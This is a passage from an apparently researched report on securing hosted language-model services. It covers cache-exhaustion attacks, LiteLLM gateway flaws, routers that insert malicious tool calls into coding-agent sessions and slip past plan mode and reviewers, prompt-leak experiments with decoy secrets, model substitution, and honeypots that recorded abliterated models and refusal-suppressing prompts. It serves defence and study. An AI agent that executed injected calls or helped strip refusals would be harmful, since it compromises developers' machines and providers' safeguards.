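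The protection ends when the key-value cache is full. New requests then have to wait, and by default vLLM serves them in order of arrival. If the first in line needs more memory than is free, the smaller requests behind it have to wait too. The engine may also interrupt a running request to free its memory and later recompute what it discarded. An attacker who keeps the cache nearly full can cause a lot of recomputation with a few additional tokens.

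Wang and colleagues designed an attack that fills the cache and keeps it full. The average wait for the first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds with one model and from 0.13 to 98 seconds with another. Each attack cost less than a dollar at the prices the researchers assumed, and it was cheaper during busy periods, when other customers had already filled part of the cache.

Attacks that lengthen answers and attacks that put pressure on the scheduler differ less than these figures suggest. In the same study, an older attack that only lengthens answers raised the wait for the first token to more than 13 seconds on a third model, a longer wait than the new attack caused with ordinary text prompts. Long answers harm other users only once they fill the server's memory, which is why *Chatter Attack* hardly delayed anyone on a server with more than 80 percent of its cache free.

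The tests used vLLM's default settings, with no limit on how much memory one customer could take. When eight graphics processors shared the work, the same attack no longer disrupted the service. A large provider is probably harder to exhaust than a company running a model on one machine, although large providers also attract attackers with more accounts.

### Limits that match the cost

The most direct defence against a full cache is a limit on the memory each customer can occupy. The example server's 20-gigabyte cache holds about 150,000 tokens. If each customer is limited to 15,000, a single attacker can fill only a tenth of it. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can spread requests over several accounts, so the limit should apply to the person or company behind them, for instance by grouping accounts with the same payment details. However, it is harder to identify that person or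 company than an account, and an attacker with stolen keys can still get around the limit.

The engine can also let small requests pass a large one that is waiting, or share its time evenly among customers. Both reduce the queue, but requests already running still compete for memory, and a strict scheme may leave customers with long documents waiting too long. Sending streamed text in larger pieces also helps, because it hides the tiny delays between tokens that the attackers used to estimate how full the cache was.

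Rate limits need to cover the number of tokens generated as well as the number of requests. Some services let a customer request several answers to one prompt. A request for 8 answers of up to 4,000 tokens each can produce 32,000 tokens, but a limit on requests counts it as one. The provider can deduct all 32,000 tokens from the customer's allowance when the request arrives and return any that the model doesn't use. If it counts tokens only after the answers are finished, a customer can start many large requests before the limit takes effect.

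The travel agency has to protect itself in the same way, because it pays for whatever its visitors make the model write. Its server should set the maximum length and the number of answers itself, and limit each visitor's usage separately. A packing list for Lisbon fits in 500 tokens. If the agency sets that as the maximum, it would pay for 500 tokens instead of 13,000 when a visitor tricks the model into very long reasoning.

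## Gateways, resellers and self-hosted servers

A customer's request may pass through an intermediary before it reaches the company that runs the model. A business may send its requests through its own gateway, so that its teams share one set of keys and one bill. It may use a router, a commercial gateway such as OpenRouter that passes each request to one of many providers. Or it may buy access from a reseller that offers well-known models at a discount. Each intermediary handles the whole request, so it can do harm even if the customer and the provider have secured their machines.

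### What an intermediary can read and change

Web traffic normally travels over TLS, the protocol that encrypts data between two machines. If the travel agency uses a router, there are two encrypted connections, one from the agency to the router and one from the router to the provider. An eavesdropper on either connection gets only encrypted data. But the router decrypts the request, reads the model name to decide where to send it, and encrypts it again before sending it on. It also decrypts and re-encrypts the answer on the way back.

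A dishonest or hacked router can therefore copy a visitor's question, including any passport number in it. If the agency supplies its own provider key, the router can use or sell the key. It can also send the question to a cheaper model, change the price of a tour in the answer, or add a tool call for the agency's software to run. The agency's logs would show only what the router returned, and the provider's logs would show only what the router sent, so nobody would find a change without comparing the two.

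Honest routers may also keep a lot of data. According to *Router*, Slack's directory page for a service run by the company Ramp, the service records prompts, answers and tool calls by default and keeps them for a year. Customers can turn the recording off, but this does not delete what the service has already stored.

An intermediary can also hide its customers from the provider. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of copying the abilities of American models, partly through aggregators that automatically obscure who is sending the requests. The method is plausible whether or not the accusations are right, because a provider that receives thousands of people's requests under one router's account can't easily tell which requests come from the same customer.

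### The LiteLLM flaws

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that companies install on their own servers to reach about 140 AI providers. A gateway may hold keys for all the providers a company uses and permissions for its cloud account, which is why Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes gateways as an attractive target. On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point published two flaws in LiteLLM.

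The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing authorisation check, of the kind OWASP calls broken function-level authorisation. LiteLLM let any user with an account change the gateway's core configuration, which only administrators should be able to do. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, such a user could read files on the server, overwrite the administrator's credentials and run malicious code.

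The other flaw, CVE-2026-59823, allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. A gateway normally attaches a provider key to each outgoing request. With this flaw, a user could make the gateway send the request and its key to the user's own machine.

TechRadar gives severity scores of 8.7 out of 10 for the missing check and 5.3 for the request forgery. CodeAnt AI's *Missing Authorization in LiteLLM AI Gateway* gives the missing check 8.8, probably because it uses a different version of the scoring system. The request forgery score may seem low, given what LLMjacking has cost some victims.

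Check Point advises everyone with a LiteLLM version older than 1.83.9 to upgrade. Following that advice is safer, although PointGuard AI's *LiteLLM Proxy Misconfig Enables Remote Code Execution (CVE-2026-35029)* gives 1.83.0 as the version that fixed the missing check. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in LiteLLM* (2026) had already listed that flaw on 7 April, so it was not new in October.

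Version 1.83.9 is also vulnerable. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three further flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the complete fix came in version 1.83.14-stable, released on 2 May. A company still vulnerable in October had therefore probably missed updates for more than five months.

Updating has its own risk. In March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the main download site for Python software, and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. A company can protect itself by approving each version before its servers install it, as long as the approval doesn't take months.

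The number of companies the flaws affected is hard to estimate. TechRadar reports more than 90 million LiteLLM downloads a month, while Infosecurity Magazine reports almost 100,000. The lower figure looks doubtful because Docker Hub alone has recorded more than 240 million downloads, which would take 200 years at 100,000 a month. Even an accurate count would not show how many gateways are in use, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly.

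Microsoft (2026) describes a compromised LiteLLM gateway. It also describes an intrusion into RAGFlow, another tool for building AI applications, in which attackers tried to intercept newly entered provider credentials. Check Point recommends replacing all stored keys if there is any sign of unauthorised access. It also recommends logging in as a restricted user and trying the forbidden actions, because the LiteLLM settings could show a restriction that the server did not enforce.

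### Routers that alter tool calls

The researchers at Obsidian Security also showed that a hacked gateway can insert tool calls into the answers it passes to a coding agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such an attack succeeds. They assumed that the provider was honest and that the attacker controlled only the router.

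The team wrote 400 malicious tool calls, which ran harmful code, planted bugs, stole private data or installed compromised packages. They inserted each call once per task into recorded sessions of three real programming tasks, making 1,200 runs for every combination of settings. Depending on the run, the router replaced the model's whole answer, added the call to the genuine answer, rewrote the explanation to match the call, or generated a new answer around it.

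None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any malicious calls. This is unsurprising in settings where the agent acts without asking for approval, but stricter settings also failed. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is only an instruction to the model, and the router adds its command after the model has answered. Automatic reviews failed because the review requests went through the same router. The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which the developer approves actions as they arise, and an attentive developer might have stopped some of the calls.

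A developer who looked only at the finished work would probably not notice the attack. With Claude Code, the share of tasks completed fell by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. In one run, an agent assigned to fix a bug in a code-checking tool downloaded a script from the internet and executed it at the fourth step.

Fu and colleagues then tested two defences on Claude Code. One was an allowlist of internet domains and software packages. The other was a separate model that reviewed calls before the agent carried them out. The researchers tried four models as reviewers and contacted them directly so that the router could not interfere.

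| What the router did | Malicious calls blocked by the allowlist | Blocked by the reviewer, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the answer | 34.9% | 49.9–64.4% |
| Added a call | 44.1% | 40.3–51.1% |
| Added a call and rewrote the explanation | 31.1% | 41.5–51.8% |
| Generated a new answer around the call | 30.8% | 39.1–50.8% |

The allowlist can't stop a call that involves no domain or package, such as one that writes a bug into a file. Because it applies a fixed rule, it should have blocked about the same share whether the router replaced the answer or added to it. The study doesn't explain the gap between 34.9 and 44.1 percent.

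Claude Code did not send the reviewers edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious calls, so even a perfect reviewer could have blocked only 88 percent. The reviewers also blocked harmless calls. When the router replaced the answer, the best-performing reviewer blocked 74 harmless calls and 745 malicious ones, while the allowlist blocked 231 harmless calls and 419 malicious ones. When the router added a call and rewrote the explanation, one reviewer blocked more harmless calls than malicious ones.

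The 400 calls were invented, so these percentages don't predict how a real attack would go. But there is some evidence that real routers misbehave. Fu and colleagues cite a survey of 428 routers in which nine (2 percent) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (4 percent) misused credentials that passed through them. Those rates are high for a service that receives a company's source code.

Providers could prevent the tampering by signing their answers with a private key. The agent would check the signature with the matching public key before acting. The signature has to cover the request as well as the answer, or a router could reply with a genuine answer to a different question. Routers that translate between API formats would also need to pass on the original text.

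### Two million decoy secrets

A customer can't normally tell whether an intermediary has copied a prompt. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested for copying by putting decoy secrets in prompts and waiting for someone to use them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), he reports planting decoys in two million prompts in an experiment that ran from July to November 2026. The decoys included web addresses and keys for AWS accounts that contained nothing of value.

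The most serious finding was that attackers had apparently broken into at least three companies that host models. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, thieves took a couple of hundred AWS keys in the worst case, tested some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* adds that the thieves looked through the accounts' storage, tried to activate AI models and created new users so they could return. Thieves who resell stolen access to models take the same steps. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

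Moore also found resellers that read and kept customers' prompts. They did not need to break in, because ordinary logging gave them the text.

His third finding concerned privacy settings. Many services offer "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts or answers. The systems of a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October, and in about two-thirds of those marked as private. The higher figure for private prompts may just reflect the routes those prompts took, but the setting clearly did not keep them from the laboratory. The page *Geheimnisse, die KI anvertraut wurden, von Unbekannten ausgenutzt* describes a link that someone in China opened 24 days after Moore had sent it. A tool that fetches links for the model might open an address within seconds, but somebody must have stored an address that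 was opened 24 days later.

### Tracing a leak to its source

Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider, so any use of a secret identified the prompt it came from. The prompt might have passed through several companies, so to help find which one had leaked the secret, he sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers. If secrets leak through one reseller but not another, the first is the likely source. At one hosting company, attackers had secrets from requests that the company had rejected before the model ran, so Moore concluded that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the system.

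Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes, partly from error messages, and that hundreds of them included a system the team could not identify.

OpenRouter replied that its own systems had not been breached. It removed three providers, told the customers who might be affected, and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints until they pass new tests. It also plans to use decoy secrets itself. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* name the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. All three companies published explanations.

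| Company | Its explanation | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded samples of stored prompts | Prompts from June and July |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API | 28 May to 11 November |

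A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its models from OpenRouter voluntarily while it tests its security.

Novita's mistake did not involve an attacker, and a customer who had chosen an American host would have had no sign of it. The mistake may also explain some of the visits from China. Root.cz names MiniMax as the malicious provider in two of three cases of misuse, but UA.News's fuller account separates MiniMax's visits to secret addresses from the thefts of keys. MiniMax has apparently not responded publicly.

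The experiment doesn't show that all providers leak prompts. The easiest way for customers to protect themselves is to keep working credentials out of prompts. A filter can remove strings that look like keys before a request leaves the customer's network, but it won't detect other confidential material, such as a merger plan.

### Model substitution

A reseller can also charge for an expensive model and send the request to a cheaper one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. They found deceptive claims about which model was answering, and 187 academic papers that had relied on such services. Some published results may therefore describe a different model from the one named in the paper.

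Asking the model for its name is a poor test, because a reseller can add a system instruction that tells it what to reply. It is better to send the same prompts to the reseller and to the official service many times and compare the answers. Suppose the real model recommends a jacket for Lisbon in 64 percent of its answers and the cheaper one in 45 percent. If p and q are the two rates, the number of answers needed from each service is roughly:

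n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The constant 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With p = 0.64 and q = 0.45, n is about 104, which is affordable. But if the reseller substitutes the cheaper model in only one request out of ten, the overall rate falls only to 0.621, and n rises to about 10,000. A reseller that recognises the test prompts can avoid detection by sending them to the real model.

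Practical tests use many prompts and compare whole answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) used one such test and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers measurably different from those of Meta's published weights. The differences don't prove cheating, because compressing a model to save memory or using different settings would also change its answers.

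*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) concludes that text-only tests are poor at detecting subtle model substitutions, and that log-probabilities are better evidence where available. Providers have since withdrawn log-probabilities from many models, which has made it harder to catch a dishonest reseller. A signed answer that included the model's name would be much simpler to check.

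### Self-hosted servers on the open internet

Moore advises running models on one's own hardware where possible. This removes the intermediary, but a company that does so has to protect its own server, and many don't. Ollama, a free program commonly used to run models whose weights are public, doesn't require a password by default.

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites two counts of Ollama servers that a stranger can reach. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed nearly 20,000, and a separate study found 152,137 over 362 days. The larger number is cumulative, so it includes servers that were online only briefly.

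The security company Intruder reported in The Hacker News that it had sent "Hello" to more than 5,200 Ollama servers that listed a model. About 1,600 of them (31 percent) answered without asking for authentication. The others weren't necessarily protected, since some may have been switched off or too slow to reply. Many of the servers passed requests on to paid models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so strangers could use those models at the owner's expense.

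A server's reply to "Hello" doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. To observe attacks, researchers set up honeypots, which are decoy servers with no legitimate users, and record what visitors try to do. Honeypots reveal attackers' methods but not how many real servers attackers have broken into.

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one campaign, somebody tried to make the servers connect to an outside machine, similar to the LiteLLM request forgery. GreyNoise thought they might be researchers going too far. In the other, somebody used two internet addresses to send simple questions and find out which models would reply. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular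 LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) reports that these messages included "hi" 32,716 times, and that both addresses had previously been used to exploit other software.

GreyNoise believes the second campaign was preparing a list of targets, Arghire reported for SecurityWeek. Stevens (2026) suggests in *How many states are there in the United States?* that people who send such questions may only want free use of a model. Both could be true, since a list of open servers is useful for either purpose.

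Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers for 84 days, from June to September 2026, and recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Large totals like this are a poor guide to the number of attackers, because a single address sent 63,690 requests to one decoy. About 79 percent of the requests only checked the software version or listed the available models, and another 19 percent sent text to the model, usually a sum or a greeting. Senders asked for harmful content, such as a drug recipe, in only 19 prompts.

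The remaining 3,983 requests, just over 1 percent, were attempts to change the models on the server. Some callers tried to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been altered to remove refusals. On a hosted service, a caller has to get around refusal training, but a caller who can change the models on a server can install one with its refusals already removed. There were 29 attempts to create a model under the name of an official one, and 27 requests contained instructions for the model to ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. Other callers tried to read password files or run software that mines cryptocurrency. None of these attempts could succeed, because the decoys had no model behind them and did not run anything.

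The decoys also received 172 system prompts telling the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM-5.2, two more capable models. The study doesn't explain the purpose of these prompts, but a reseller passing off a cheap model as an expensive one would need this kind of instruction.

There is better evidence that people use open servers. Between March and May 2026, Zenity (2026) caught three operators using its decoy servers to run hacking tools. Two used automated programs for breaking into systems, and the third used a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress refusals. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) describes another experiment, in which strangers found a researcher's decoy, gave it the names of popular models and listed it in directories of free services. The decoy then received a real coding agent's session, including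 the conversation history, from a developer who had chosen the free service without knowing who ran it.

### What the operator has to supply

A company that runs its own model gets very little protection beyond the refusal training in the weights. It has to provide the other protections that a commercial provider would include.

Authentication is the most urgent addition, because limits on individual users cannot work without it. The company can make Ollama accept connections only from its own machines and put a gateway with a login in front. The gateway then needs regular updates, as LiteLLM's history shows. The inference engine needs them too, because valid requests can crash it or corrupt other users' answers.

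Ordinary users should be able to ask questions but not download, replace or delete models. A separate administrative account can make these changes, preferably using an approved list of models, so that nobody installs an abliterated model under a familiar name. The company should also block outgoing connections except to addresses the server needs. An attacker who tricks the server into contacting another machine will then usually get nothing.

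A company that runs a model on its own server has no content filter unless it installs one, and no abuse team to notice an account that sends thousands of suspicious prompts. The company has to limit each user's tokens and memory, keep logs detailed enough to investigate an incident, and decide who reads them and when to delete them. If the model can use tools, those tools should run in an isolated environment with access to as few files and credentials as possible.

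Looking after its own server is a lot of work for a travel agency that only wants to answer questions about Lisbon. Moore recommends that companies that can't run their own models deal directly with a major provider, and the agency would probably be safer doing that than hosting a model itself.

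## How providers control access, test interfaces and detect abuse

A company that hosts its own model usually knows its users, while a commercial provider sells access to strangers. The provider can check customers' identities before unlocking sensitive features, test that its rules work on every endpoint, and monitor traffic for abuse. It needs all three measures because verified customers can lose their API keys and harmful requests can get past well-tested rules.

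### Checking who owns an account

A provider may know little more about an account's owner than an email address and a credit card. In April 2025 OpenAI was considering requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its upcoming models (Singh, *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*, 2025). According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may now ask for a business check, an identity check or both. It can check a business by comparing the applicant's details with company registers and tax records. For the identity check, a person photographs a physical government document and may have to take a selfie.

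Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so an abuser who wants 100 verified accounts needs 100 people's documents. Criminals can buy or borrow documents, but that costs more than inventing email addresses. An identity check can't show what a customer intends to do, and it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen API key.

### Approval for sensitive work

Providers ask for more evidence before they relax a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of approval for security work.

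| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of power grids and similar systems | Organisations | 25 |

A testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to supply evidence such as a recognised accreditation. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Proof of identity may not be enough, because in October 2026 Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed other factors in its decisions, including the risk that somebody could compel an organisation to share its access.

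Anthropic also restricts credentials. Red Team and Specialized users of its API can't use API keys. Defense users can use keys that expire within seven days, but only until 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation instead. With this method, a customer's program proves its identity through a system the customer already uses, such as its cloud platform, and receives a short-lived token. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they meet some other requirements, such as background checks on staff.

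Administrators of API accounts assign the approval to a workspace, which can't be the default one. This makes it less likely that an existing application will accidentally get relaxed safeguards. If an organisation exceeds its tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

The approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to work for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. An approved firm therefore may not run a public chat window on its credential, though Anthropic still has to detect violations.

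OpenAI's approvals are similarly specific. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, each one covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and "the model ID alone doesn't grant access". Guessing the location of Claude Mythos Preview would have been useless against a check like that. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, customers must also list the internet addresses they will send requests from.

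### Suspending one user

The travel agency has one account, but thousands of people may use its chat window. If one visitor keeps asking for malware and the provider suspends the agency, everybody else loses the service. The agency can reduce this risk by attaching an opaque identifier to each visitor's requests.

If a customer of OpenAI's cyber models doesn't send such identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation. If the customer does send them, OpenAI can suspend only the affected user, after warnings and human review. A customer that thinks the decision is wrong can ask OpenAI to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

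OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes other measures, which currently apply to suspicious biology and chemistry requests. OpenAI may first delay a streamed answer while it runs more checks, which means only a short wait for an honest user. When it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks the identifier completely. Blocking needs much stronger evidence than a delay does because OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier.

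Sending identifiers is optional at both companies. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* both advise customers to hash them, which replaces an email address, for example, with a string that doesn't show it. A plain hash is weak protection, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for a match. The agency can prevent this by using a secret key to compute a message authentication code, as it would for a signed conversation history.

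If the agency uses a gateway, the gateway has to pass the information on. OpenRouter uses the customer's identifier to create a separate hashed identity for each user. Requests without an identifier share one identity per account, so a provider's block on one visitor can affect everyone using that account. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a similar feature for providers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

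Abusers can get around identifiers. For instance, a visitor without a login may receive a new identifier by clearing the browser's cookies. OpenAI suggests that businesses require a login, but few people would open an account to ask the agency about the weather in Lisbon. The agency would do better to limit the length of its answers, which OpenAI also recommends.

### Testing every combination

A sound rule may not work on every endpoint. According to OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, the company's text APIs accept the end-user identifier in one field, its image API in another, and its live-audio API in a header. If the agency adds image generation and overlooks this difference, OpenAI can't tell the agency's visitors apart in image requests. Providers can make the same kind of mistake with their own rules, and they can check for it by testing every combination of endpoint, feature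 and account.

Suppose a provider has three endpoints (chat, batch and compatibility), four restricted features and three account tiers, which gives 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 cases. Before testing, its engineers write down whether the service should accept or reject each case. The rules are the same on all three endpoints.

| Feature | Ordinary account | Verified organisation | Approved for security work |
|---|---|---|---|
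| Log-probabilities | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Restricted cyber model | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Relaxed content filter | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Zero data retention | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The 36 cases consist of 15 acceptances and 21 rejections. The last row is a likely source of mistakes because a programmer might assume that each tier includes everything in the one below. The highest tier lacks an option that the middle tier has, because approval for security work normally requires the provider to keep logs, as in Anthropic's programme.

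The requests that the service should accept help show that the tests work. If the test accounts' keys have expired, the service rejects all 36 requests, and a suite that checked only for rejections would still pass. The engineers also need to confirm that an accepted feature took effect.

The number of test cases grows quickly. The chat and compatibility endpoints can return an answer whole or as a stream, but batch jobs don't stream, so there are 60 cases instead of 36. Supporting an old API version alongside the current one doubles this to 120. If the provider sells the model directly and through three cloud partners, the total is 480. At one request a second, the whole set takes eight minutes, short enough to run at every release. The provider should also run it between releases, because its partners may update their systems at other times.

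If a customer of OpenAI's cyber models has zero data retention, a policy error may arrive partway through a streamed answer. A test that checks only the start of the answer would miss the error and record the request as accepted.

A cloud partner may also lack a control entirely. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic's cyber programme requires by default. For now, Anthropic offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from its data retention rule.

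A single round of tests can miss a fault that affects only a few machines. If 2 percent of the servers still run old software during a staged release, one request has a 2 percent chance of reaching one of them. It takes 149 requests to have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one, because 1 − 0.98^149 is about 0.95. Testing each server before it receives customers' requests is more reliable.

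Some faults appear only when a caller combines two features, such as logit bias and log-probabilities. The four features in the example form six pairs, so testing the pairs on every endpoint and tier adds 54 cases to the original 36.

### Why most alarms are false

Some abuse consists of requests that every rule allows. Providers look for it by running automated detectors on their traffic, but because abuse is rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms.

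Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are abusive. A detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

True alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90

False alarms = 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000

Share of alarms that are correct = 90 / 1,090 ≈ 8%

If every alarm came from a different account and the provider automatically banned each of those accounts, it would ban about 11 honest customers for each abuser. A person reviewing the alarms at three minutes each would need about 55 hours. An alarm this unreliable may justify a short delay or a closer look, but not a ban.

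Providers can greatly reduce the share of investigations that target honest users by counting alarms per account. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and ten of those accounts each send ten abusive requests. The provider investigates only accounts with at least three alarms. All ten abusive accounts will almost certainly reach that threshold. Each honest account has about a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of reaching it, so one or two of the 9,990 honest accounts will be flagged on average. About seven out of eight flagged accounts are then abusive.

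This assumes false alarms hit honest customers at random, which is unrealistic. A customer like the forensic engineering firm, whose forklift searches set off the violence filter, would look more suspicious with each alarm. A person who knows what the customer does for a living should therefore review an account before the provider suspends it. Abusers can also send one abusive request from each of 100 accounts, so that no account reaches three alarms. The provider would then have to recognise that the accounts belong together.

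### A detector tested on a simulated provider

Providers rarely publish examples of confirmed abuse, partly because attackers could study them to learn what triggers detection. In September 2026, Lee therefore simulated the users, attackers and countermeasures of his hypothetical provider. He trained a detector on the simulated sessions, using signs such as the number and timing of requests and links between accounts.

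Lee scored the detector against three sets of labels. Each row below uses the alarm threshold at which the detector flags 1 percent of the sessions labeled honest in that set.

| Labels used for scoring | Sessions labelled abusive | Share of these caught | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, known only to the simulator | 3.22% | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Verdicts confirmed by investigators | 0.70% | 80.1% | 36.0% |
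| Everyday records, with delays and errors | 1.47% | 37.9% | 36.0% |

Every row uses the same detector, but the threshold differs because different sessions are labeled honest in each set of labels. Measured against the everyday records, the detector seems to miss most abuse and to raise mostly false alarms. Many of those apparent false alarms would be attacks that were not recorded as abuse, since the detector ranks truly abusive sessions above honest ones almost perfectly. Before replacing a detector that seems poor, a provider could have investigators examine a random sample of sessions to check whether incorrect labels explain the poor results.

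The result in the first row also depends on how common abuse is. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same but only 1 session in 10,000 was abusive, about 1 alarm in 100 would be correct. Lee thinks the share of abusive requests on a real service could be from 0.01 to 5 percent.

Lee also tried to identify the type of attack so that the right team could deal with it. Choosing the most probable label worked badly because 98 percent of the traffic was honest, and most close cases were therefore labelled honest. Lee measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When he required 95 percent confidence before labelling a session honest, and ranked the other labels against their own thresholds, the average F1 rose from 0.295 to 0.489. The score for jailbreaks rose from 0.006 to 0.83, but the score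 for stolen-key abuse (LLMjacking) fell from 0.451 to 0.337. A milder rule raised the stolen-key score to 0.608, so a provider mainly worried about that attack would prefer it.

Attacks would probably be harder to detect in real traffic than in Lee's simulation. Lee built certain warning signs into the simulated attackers, and the detector then found those signs, so its success is partly circular. His attackers also stick to one kind of attack, while real ones can switch. The detection rates are therefore a poor guide to what a provider can expect. His finding about labels seems more likely to hold for real providers, since they also have late and missing verdicts.

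### Abuse from many accounts

A limit on each account's requests does little to stop someone who has thousands of accounts. Lee cites Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so even a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would have allowed that many exchanges in a single day.

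A shared limit for one operator's accounts works only if the provider can link them. The accounts may share a device or an internet address, or have signed up within a few days of each other. The timing of requests can also help. In Lee's simulation, an account extracting the model's knowledge sends about as many requests as an honest heavy user, but the gaps between its requests typically vary by 8 seconds, compared with 45 for the honest user. None of these signs is proof; for example, a university's students may share an internet address and all sign up in the first week of term.

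Suspending the accounts one at a time may achieve little. Lee's more capable attackers move a suspended account's work to the remaining ones, which can take on up to three times their usual load. If a group has 12 accounts and the provider suspends four, the other eight can keep the total the same by each doing 50% more work. The total falls only with the ninth suspension. Lee chose these numbers himself, but they show why a provider might wait and suspend the whole group at once, even though the abuse continues in the meantime.

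### How long to keep prompts

To link accounts, a provider needs a record of their activity, but many customers don't want it to store their prompts. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval to have their content excluded from these logs.

Anthropic has stricter rules for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. It normally keeps their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud, according to its *Covered Models*. The rule mainly affected businesses with zero data retention. It changed nothing for users of consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

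Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the company can't just check each exchange and discard it, because sophisticated misuse can involve many sessions and accounts. That is a good reason to keep some records, but it doesn't show that 30 days is the right period. Lee assumed that investigators take a median of 90 days to confirm an extraction campaign, and by then 30-day logs would be gone unless the provider had already opened an investigation. A year of session summaries, with timings and detector scores but no prompts, might be more useful against slow campaigns than a month of full text.

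Anthropic is also introducing a compromise, which it planned to make broadly available in autumn 2026. A customer can store the logs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic and send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This should suit a bank whose credential has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief, but it is less convincing if the employee who receives the warnings is the abuser. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models for internal applications without retention.

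In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a different approach called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers will probably accept this more readily than stored transcripts, but it gives reviewers less evidence for deciding whether an alarm is false.

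Privacy can also disadvantage the customer. On its cyber models, OpenAI blocks individual suspicious requests from organisations with zero data retention, in addition to its usual checks. These customers may see more mistaken refusals because, as the earlier example showed, a request is easier to misjudge without its history.

### Legal protection for researchers

Outside researchers found many of the faults in hosted services, including the shared caches and the chatbot plugins that accepted forged histories. To prove that a permission check is missing, a researcher has to send a request that their account isn't allowed to make. That request looks like an attack in the provider's logs, and it may breach the provider's terms or the law.

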